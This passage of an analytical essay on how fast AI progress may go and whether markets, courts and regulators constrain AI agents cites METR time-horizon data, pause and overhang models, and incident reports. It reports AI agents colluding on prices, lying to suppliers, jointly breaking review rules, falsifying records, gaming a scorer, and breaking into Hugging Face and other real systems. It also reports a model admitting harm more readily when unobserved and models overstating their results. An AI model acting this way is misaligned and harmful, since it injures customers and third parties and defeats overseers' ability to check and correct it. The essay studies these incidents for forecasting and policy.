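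METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in its view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully automated research less than a year away. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

### What AI researchers can and can't do yet

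How soon h falls depends on which research tasks still need people. One way to track this is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using a large set of tasks, mostly in software. At first the horizon was doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

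A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year. At that rate, going from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a full working year of 2,000 hours would take just under two years, compared with about three and a half at the old rate. A forecaster using the 2025 trend would therefore expect institutions to have nearly twice as long to prepare.

An AI that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough to leave unattended. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, by METR's figures, public models in early 2026 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but an hour and a half at 80%. The ratio between the two horizons has stayed roughly constant, so at the current pace models reach 80% success on a task about 11 months after they reach 50%. In the same report, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours that its software had scored as successes, and judged at least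 16% of them illegitimate.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most research. Its November update included some tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check each answer, but nobody can check in the same way whether a research direction was worth choosing.

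OpenAI's figures come from tasks its researchers had given to agents. It estimated how long a person would have needed for each one. Between March and October 2026, the share that agents finished unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

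If a person needs 20 minutes to check an agent's work on a three-hour task, and has to do the task from scratch when the agent has failed, then at a 46% success rate the average task takes almost two hours of human time. The person gets through tasks about 1.5 times as fast as without the agent. At 90% success, they would be 4.7 times as fast. Even a perfect agent would make them only nine times as fast, because each check would still take 20 minutes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that checking is a burden, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

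It is harder to say how fast the real-world horizon is growing. In October, agents' success rate fell from 46% to 35% when the length of the task doubled. If it fell by another 11 points with the next doubling, agents would complete about 24% of tasks of eight to 16 hours, roughly what they managed in March on tasks a quarter as long. The horizon would then have doubled twice in seven months, close to METR's pace. But Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the task length OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. High reliability on short tasks may be improving more slowly than occasional success on long ones. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial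 ya completan casi la* (2026).

Naam is right that the level is much lower in practice. Agents complete about half of OpenAI's tasks that take two to four hours, whereas on METR's tasks they reach that success rate at 27 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the difference is roughly a year of progress. It would delay a sudden transition by about a year if both trends continued, and by far more if Naam is right that the gap is widening.

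Finding new ideas looks like the hardest part of AI research to automate. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still fell short of it.

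AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar experiment. Researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars to work on them. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. Some of the agents' proposed directions had impressed them, but the agents dropped these after testing them on poor or artificial data. The agents responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course, and they left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and two cases are very few, but the pattern is what one would expect from Epoch AI's test.

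TasteVal seems to point the other way, since Opus 5.5 beat every expert on it. This may be because TasteVal supplies the question, and a model that is excellent at choosing experiments for a given question can still be poor at noticing which question deserves six months of work. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models Epoch AI named, and may simply be better.

OpenAI's staff describe much the same division of labour. Infobae reports that they credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Two months later, some of the people who worked on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. An OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long.

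Cost might also slow automation. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a person makes more progress per dollar than an AI. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models tested had horizons ranging from zero to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, achieved a gain of about 1.5%. Opus 4.8 is already an old model, but the method tests whether AI researchers remain worth their cost after the easy improvements are gone, which the software explosion requires.

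### Why the economy moves more slowly

AI may not spread through the economy at the same speed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a slow spread in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing methods, building products with them, and the much longer process of organisations learning to use those products. Factories had electric motors for decades before they became much more productive, because owners first had to rebuild the factories around the motors and retrain the workers. Hospitals and banks have to answer for serious mistakes they make with AI, so they will adopt it carefully however capable it is.

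Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headline figures about AI use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown greatly since then. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

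So far this has had little visible effect on productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in US businesses outside farming had grown 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires world output to double in four years, which is about 19% growth a year.

If revenue kept growing eightfold a year from the $90 billion a year that the blog 01.me estimated for early 2026, it would reach $5.8 trillion in two years, more than Japan's entire output. Customers would pay that much only if AI was doing a large part of the world's work. So either revenue growth will slow sharply, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or the productivity figures will soon be very different.

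In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor and Narayanan now call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but still think that changes in people and organisations will determine the pace of AI's effects. They also see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

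This argument is strong for hospitals, banks and factories but much weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model to help build the next one without selling it to anyone first. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that by mid-August OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a researcher worked, and that they had exceeded the human total only since June. By October the figure was 5.7. These figures measure hours of activity rather than useful results, but no hospital could have changed how it works this much in four months. Slow adoption of AI elsewhere would not slow a software intelligence explosion inside an AI company, as long as the company had the money and chips to continue.

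Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an AI confined to a data centre has little power over the world. Organisations would have to give it access to bank accounts, factories or weapons, and each could refuse. This argument holds while the AI depends on being given access, but it is less reassuring if the AI can break into computer systems or persuade people to help it.

### Models the public can't buy

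Markets and courts respond mostly to AI that people use. A customer can't leave a supplier over a model the supplier has never sold, and a rival can't match an ability it doesn't know about. So the date when an AI first becomes able to do something has to be recorded separately from the date when it reaches the public.

The difference between released and unreleased models is already large enough to affect how fast AI appears to be improving. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that one of them, Claude Mythos, was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October 2026.

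METR has had unusual access to AI companies' internal models, which for its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) included the most capable ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged that in early 2026 internal models could probably do tasks of 16 hours or more half the time, compared with 12 hours for public models. At an 80% success rate, the internal models reached three to four hours and the public ones an hour and a half. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, the gap at 80% amounts to a lead of about four or five months.

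The gap may have widened since. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the models had been hard to control in tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could release the strongest of them safely. The report relied on unnamed insiders and included no measurements, so we can't tell from it how many months ahead the internal models are.

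A constant delay before public release matters more as progress speeds up, as does a constant lead over rivals. At the current pace, a model five months ahead of the public can do tasks 2.6 times as long as the best public model can. If the time horizon doubled every month, it could do tasks 32 times as long. As progress sped up, an auditor who used the best public model to check an internal model's work would fall further behind in capability, even if the delay stayed at five months.

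Holding a model back also turns smooth progress into a jump for everyone outside the company. If a company released nothing for a year while progress continued at the current pace, its next model could do tasks ten times as long as its last released model could. The new model could then reach customers within weeks, because the machines that serve them are already running. A developer might have good reasons for the delay, but customers, insurers and courts would lose the chance to learn from the intermediate models.

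A company could also keep its best models for internal research instead of selling them. Economic statistics would show ordinary growth while AI research inside the company ran at five or ten times its old speed. If the company later released the result and economic output doubled within a year, without a four-year doubling first, the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test, even though the company's researchers had watched it build up gradually for years.

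## Are AI systems and their makers being constrained now?

AI agents already set prices, run small shops and work together in groups of hundreds, so recent events offer a partial test of predictions about a gradual transition. The test is only partial because people can still switch these agents off. On Hanson's account, agents that have to win customers and keep their agreements should mostly behave well, because misconduct costs them money. On Salib and Goldstein's account, the law can't deter an agent that owns nothing, so a lawsuit against a company doesn't prove that anything constrains its agents.

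### Sellers that never made an agreement

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether pricing agents built on language models would compete with each other. Two agents sold similar products for different firms over 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for itself, and set a price. The researchers told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

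In 42 runs with GPT-4, prices settled above the competitive level. In February 2026, the researchers repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.2. Each unit cost 1 to make. Competing firms would have charged 1.47, and a monopolist owning both would have charged 1.92. The agents charged 1.79 on average in the last 50 rounds, so their margin on each unit was 68% higher than under competition.

Fear of retaliation can keep prices this high without any agreement. Under the experiment's demand formula, two firms that both charge 1.92 earn 33.75 each per round. If one cuts its price to 1.66, it earns about 41 until the other reacts. If the other then drops to the competitive price, both end up earning about 22. The firm that cut first gains about 7 once, then loses more than 11 in every later round.

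The agents behaved as if they expected this. They responded to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. Fish and colleagues also restarted runs partway through and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. That agent then set substantially higher prices.

Salib and Goldstein use the same logic to argue that repeated trade can keep humans and AIs at peace, but here the two sellers cooperate at their customers' expense.

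US price-fixing law is hard to apply to this kind of collusion because it generally requires an agreement, and two agents that have never exchanged a message haven't made one in the ordinary sense. Regulators can still put pressure on the firms. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have already adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

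Competition between different agents lowered prices a little. In some GPT-4 runs, one agent's instructions mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, while its rival's instructions only stressed profit. The first agent charged less and earned more, and the rival charged less than it did against a copy of itself. Firms therefore have some reason to choose the more competitive agent. Both agents still charged more than the competitive price. Small changes in wording also had effects that a regulator would find hard to predict. Telling agents to prefer early profits should make a quick price cut more attractive, yet the average price was 1.685 with that instruction and 1.689 without it.

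### Shops with nobody to enforce the rules

In 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claude lost money and that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. After the first phase, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claude for the job. Stronger models and better tools later made the shop profitable, though The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports continuing trouble with legal requirements and with people who manipulated the AI. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

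The shop's losses led Anthropic to replace the model and improve its tools, but they didn't make the shopkeeper itself more careful. At present, markets discipline AI agents mainly through owners who lose money and then change the agent. This works only when misconduct costs the owner money, as the tungsten cubes did, and not when an agent tells a lie that saves the owner money.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, has studied such cases. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can in a simulated year. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

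In a vending-machine test in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for a drink and immediately charged $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

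The other models repeatedly complained to a simulated "management" and demanded that it fine or disqualify Opus 5. Their complaints give Hanson's argument some support, since the agents that lost out wanted the rules enforced. But management never intervened, and none of the agents was strong enough to punish another. The broken truces also suggest that conspiracies between AIs can be fragile, as Grace hoped, but an alliance to defend the law would also need its members to keep their promises.

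Andon Labs tested three newer models in September. The table combines those results with earlier ones from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
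| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, considered and rejected collusion about 30 times |

The most honest model earned the most, so models don't have to lie to do well in the simulation. But honest models don't reliably earn more. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that a model had largely stopped deceiving others and made less money than its predecessors.

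Some of the lies worked. While paying one supplier $1.35 for a soda, Opus 5.5 told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price. Customers and suppliers can punish a liar only if they find out, and this supplier had no way to check. The three newest models also told such lies when they ran the only machine, so competition can't explain them. When the models had rivals, they could also form cartels and betray them.

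The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is encouraging, but it probably came from Anthropic's training. A model doesn't carry its reputation from one simulated year into the next, so customers and rivals couldn't have taught it to behave. The improvement also hasn't been steady. Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models, but in June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8's successor, Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5 followed in July.

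The threat of failure can also make conduct worse. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters et al., 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt. The pressure to recover losses could lead the agents to choose different tools, often harmful ones such as dark-web services. A business that is about to fail has little left to lose, so a fine that would deter a healthy firm may not deter it.

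Customers may use AI agents too. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulated market from Microsoft in which buyers' and sellers' agents search, ask questions, negotiate and pay. It was designed partly to measure how easily agents fall for manipulation. If a seller's agent can fool a buyer's agent, the buyer won't know to take their business elsewhere.

Several arguments for a gradual transition depend on AIs that check other AIs. A 2026 experiment by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang, described in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita (*Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*), shows how such checks can fail. Pairs of agents did ten tasks in a row and then judged each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but an agent could send at most 1,000 per turn, so no agent could accept work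 without breaking the rule. If the agents rejected correct work, both lost a bonus.

Across ten models, the pairs broke the rule together in 66% of rounds and in 94% of the ten-task sequences. Gemini 3.7 Flash usually negotiated the breach openly, while two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 usually broke the rule without discussing it. The agents had solved 85% to 94% of the tasks correctly, so most of what they approved was sound. Many human colleagues would also ignore a rule that nobody could follow. But an inspector who shares a bonus with the person they inspect is a bad inspector, so owners who want AIs to police one another will have to give them separate rewards.

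### Hundreds of agents break in together

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The most detailed public account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, who spent six days at OpenAI. According to this account, OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. It had accidentally made some of the tasks impossible.

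About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Their main aim was to get an automated scorer to pass them. Some hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. They seem to have cared more about learning how the scorer worked than about stealing answers. According to Greenblatt (2026), they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although many tried to falsify records they thought the scorer would read.

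The agents knew that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they tended to help other agents. Of the 533 agents active at the height of the attack, more than 90% joined quickly. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. The group developed rules for sharing equipment, including a way to veto another agent's plan, though it also had conflicts. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest, sometimes under pressure from recruiters.

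So the agents could cooperate and keep rules among themselves without respecting an outsider's property. This is a small example of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear from a legal system that AIs design for themselves. It also weakens Grace's argument that plots become riskier as they grow, which assumes that each recruit might decide differently and report the plan. But Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to a single internal model. If the first few copies of a model are willing to join a plot, the next few hundred probably will be too.

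The incident fits Salib and Goldstein's view that punishment can't deter an agent with nothing to lose. An agent with an impossible task would fail if it obeyed the rules, and could do no worse by cheating. However, these agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain freedom or accumulate property. The two sides in Salib and Goldstein's model have far more at stake.

Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by models working alone. Its September 2026 assessment covers four incidents, the first three of which it had announced on 30 July. In each, Anthropic told a Claude model that a cybersecurity exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected the model to real systems. Anthropic found that the models explained away signs that the systems were real and took reckless risks to finish the exercise, but it found no attempt to hide evidence or pursue any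 other goal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August after its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence to learn what would have stopped the models. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

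Training may since have reduced the problem. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would still have missed the original incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the events as not real. Anthropic's other monitors did better, and its new live monitors reliably blocked this kind of behaviour.

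### What institutions did to the makers

Every legal response so far has targeted a company rather than an AI agent, and some of the largest are about chatbots, not agents. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits, and says it has built strong protections for young users. These are ordinary consumer cases, in which a person suffers harm and a court can order the company to pay.

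California's lawsuit of 16 November goes further, because it concerns what AI agents did during an internal test. The Los Angeles Times, in *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026), reports the state's claim that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the court accepted that claim, AI companies would have a strong reason to contain models they haven't yet sold.

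The European Union has broader powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

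The Commission may find that the law doesn't cover the incidents. Some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such tests from the AI Act, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). That would be a serious gap, because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one. Rules that apply only once a company sells a model don't cover the earlier period, when its agents may first become dangerous.

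The maximum fine is also small compared with how fast these companies are growing. Willison (2026) quotes an August news article reporting that OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than $40 billion, up 35% since the start of the quarter. A 3% fine would be about $1.2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. If weaker safeguards let a company release a profitable model two weeks earlier, it could gain more from the early release than it would lose by paying the maximum fine. Losing access to the European market would cost far more, so that threat probably deters companies more than the fine does.

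The same revenue figures suggest that customers did not punish OpenAI for the break-in, although some of the growth came before most customers could have heard about it, and a popular new model went on sale in the same month. Customers had little reason to leave in any case, because the victim was Hugging Face. Kurzweil's market test misses harm to anyone other than a company's customers.

Investors and lenders were not deterred either. In October, Mowshowitz's *AI #192* noted that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public and had arranged a $63 billion debt deal for AI chips. Its growth had picked up again after the release of Opus 5.5. Selling shares could still strengthen one constraint, because a public company has to tell its investors about serious legal risks.

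Independent investigators were quicker than the courts, but they can only tell the public what happened and can't make a company change anything. METR and Redwood published their report on 26 August, more than 11 weeks before California sued. They took no payment from OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand unedited transcripts. But they worked within limits that OpenAI had agreed to. They did not examine its safeguards or its plans for repair, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from most of their report.

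### How far AI moved before California sued

The main wave of the Hugging Face attack came on 11 July. California sued 128 days later, after about 4.2 months. METR estimates that AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so over m months it grows by a factor of

2^(m/3.6).

For California's lawsuit, this gives 2^(4.2/3.6), or about 2.2. The table applies the same calculation to other responses.

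| Response | Date in 2026 | Days after 11 July | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood publish their findings | 26 August | 46 | 1.3 times |
| Press reports of questions from the European Commission | Mid-October | About 96 | 1.8 times |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 128 | 2.2 times |
| Press reports of planned EU investigations | 4 December | 146 | 2.5 times |

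When California filed its complaint, the best models could probably do tasks about twice as long as the best models in July could. If the court then took two years to reach a judgment and the trend continued, models could by then do tasks about 100 times as long as when the case began. An order that specified how to contain the agents of July 2026 might be useless against those of late 2028.

This comparison is limited because METR measures mostly software tasks, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous or twice as hard to regulate. Some legal rules also don't become outdated when models improve. The claim that a company must guard against foreseeable harm applies to both weak and strong models, and a ruling on it would probably matter more as models grew stronger. We also can't predict from a single case how quickly courts will respond next time.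 A second, similar lawsuit is often faster because lawyers can copy the first.

A lag of one doubling also doesn't prove that institutions are too slow, because that depends on how much harm AI could do before they catch up. If California's lawyers had taken the same 128 days, the time horizon would have grown 1.3-fold with a doubling time of a year and 18-fold with a doubling time of a month.

Detecting an incident can take longer than legal action, and a court can't act on an incident that even the company hasn't noticed. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. In those seven months, the time horizon grew almost fourfold. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the incident, so Anthropic then searched about 481 million. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full independent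 investigation of an incident could also take weeks or months.

### Learning in time, or always too late?

Someone who trusts a gradual transition can point out that people caught a serious failure while it was still fairly harmless. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were capable enough to cause trouble but not to escape human control. Within five months, outside experts had studied them, OpenAI had changed how it contained its models, and a state had gone to court. Anthropic had added tests for the behaviour that its earlier ones had missed. In a sudden transition, the first agents able to break into a company might have been able to do much more damage, with no chance for people to correct the failure afterwards. The attack roughly fits Christiano's expectation that weaker versions of dangerous AI would arrive first.

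A sceptic can reply that the institutions acted only after the harm, and only on companies. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, two months before they attacked another company. No regulator, customer or court stepped in during that time. The lawsuits may give OpenAI a reason to control its agents, but they can't deter the agents directly. Each response also took long enough for stronger models to appear. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

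Both accounts fit the events so far, but they differ about what should happen next. If institutions are learning, the same failure should become rarer in later models, and outsiders should find new failures sooner. The fall from about 80% to about 30% in Anthropic's simulation is some evidence of learning, but Anthropic is cautious about how well a simulation predicts real behaviour. The evidence from Vending-Bench is mixed, since Opus 5.5 stopped colluding, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. Detection times are harder to compare because so few incidents are public.

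The improvements also depended on the companies, which don't always know how to make them. Anthropic looked for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not find a single cause. A company that a court orders to pay for a failure may still not understand why it happened.

### Good behaviour under human power

People mostly control today's agents by physical means. The agents run on companies' machines, and only for as long as the companies allow. On 12 July, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including the main coordinators, reached the end of their runs, and the attack quickly lost momentum. The agents had also found little that would help with the scorer. Fear of punishment seems to have played little part in the slowdown. An agent that could keep itself running, or pay for its own computers, would not face the same limit.

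For this reason, and because an AI may obey only while it is weak, we can infer little from its good conduct now about how it will behave once people no longer have this control. Some behaviour already seems to depend on who is watching. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answers. A model's public statements are therefore a poor guide to what it will do in private, although this result doesn't show a hidden plan.

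Simulations remove some of this human power. Nobody in Vending-Bench punished a model for lying, so GPT-6 Astra's honesty there is better evidence than honesty under strict supervision would be. But a model may guess that it is in a test and people outside the simulation will read its messages. A model's statement that it was in a simulation is also not enough to excuse bad conduct, since Mythos 5 said the same while it was attacking real systems.

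Companies' good conduct also depends on the power humans have over them. OpenAI opened its records to investigators while states could sue it, regulators could fine it and employees could talk to the press. If a company's AI became strong enough to protect it from all of them, the company might no longer see a reason to cooperate, even if its managers had sincerely welcomed oversight before.

Bad conduct is stronger evidence, because it happened while people could still stop it. More human power would have made those agents more honest only if someone had used it to watch them. The agents' recklessness on narrow tasks shows that they would ignore someone else's rights if that helped them finish, but not that they wanted property or control for its own sake. An agent that does this on a test might also do it on a more ambitious assignment, such as making its owner as rich as possible.

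## Would a deliberate slowdown make the transition gradual?

AI's time horizon roughly doubled while California was preparing its lawsuit. Lawyers can't prepare a case much faster, but companies and governments might be able to slow AI progress.

A standard objection is that a pause would backfire by creating a hardware overhang, which would replace gradual change with sudden change. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's 2023 account of a debate about pausing AI, explains the reasoning. A six-month pause might slightly slow the search for better methods, but chipmakers would keep improving their hardware. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use six months of hardware progress at once.

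### Two models of a one-year pause

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two simple models of what happens after a pause. In the resume model, progress continues at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays all later progress by a year. In the catch-up model, developers quickly return to where they would have been without the pause.

Suppose the computing power available to a leading developer triples every year, slightly faster than the recent 2.6-fold growth in the world's AI capacity. The developer then stops all larger training runs for a year. The table shows the size of its largest run relative to when the pause began.

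| Time | No pause | Resume model | Catch-up model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause begins | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Just before it ends | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Just after it ends | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| One year later | 9 | 3 | 9 |

In the resume model, every later system arrives a year late, and institutions have as much time as before to adjust to each one. In the catch-up model, the largest run triples in size at once. In practice, that run might take 100 days, and the supply of chips would keep growing during it. The developer would then make 465 days' worth of growth in 100 days, almost five times the usual pace.

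Even so, no system arrives earlier than it would have without the pause. A system due after six months arrives after twelve, and one due after two years arrives on time. People do lose experience with the systems in between. That loss matters if institutions learn mainly from accidents with weaker AI, but a legislature that just needs longer to write a law still gains some time.

AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between the two models. If developers made up half of the delay, the size of their training runs would jump 1.7-fold and remain six months behind where it would have been without the pause. Developers are unlikely to catch up fully because each advance in AI helps produce the next. A very large run goes better if the developer has already learned from one a tenth of the size. New models also speed up research, bring in revenue, attract staff and produce data, and a developer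 that had paused would have missed a year of these benefits.

Under the resume model, ability doesn't jump, but the pause still triples the number of chips that exist when each new system arrives. Its owners could therefore run up to three times as many copies.

### What stops, and how it starts again

The size of the jump also depends on what people pause. Suppose better methods make each chip three times as useful every year, so a normal year brings a ninefold improvement in total. The table assumes developers catch up as far as their chips and methods allow.

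| What stops for a year | Growth in chips | Growth in methods | Jump afterwards | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs | 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | None |
| All AI research | 3 times | None | 3 times | Six months |
| All AI research and chip production | None | None | None | One year |

The ninefold figure is an upper limit, since some improvements in method appear only in large runs. Anyone designing a pause still faces a tradeoff, because the narrowest ban is the easiest to enforce but leaves the largest overhang. AI Impacts notes that inspectors could monitor all runs above 10²⁶ operations far more easily than all runs above 10²⁰.

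A company could also keep training new models but stop releasing them. Its researchers would go on learning, and they could share the models with safety researchers outside the company. But the public would still see a jump when releases resumed.

An overhang matters only if developers evade the ban or the ban ends suddenly, for example because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a foreign breakthrough frightens the government into repealing it. AI Impacts therefore suggests planning the end of the ban in advance, perhaps with a ceiling that rises gradually. In the threefold example, a ceiling that rose 5.2-fold a year would bring developers back to the old trend after two years. Progress would be faster than before the pause but would not jump suddenly.

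### Did other technologies jump after a pause?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example of an overhang. A clear example would show steady progress, an interruption from outside, continued improvement in some essential input, and then a rapid return to the old trend.

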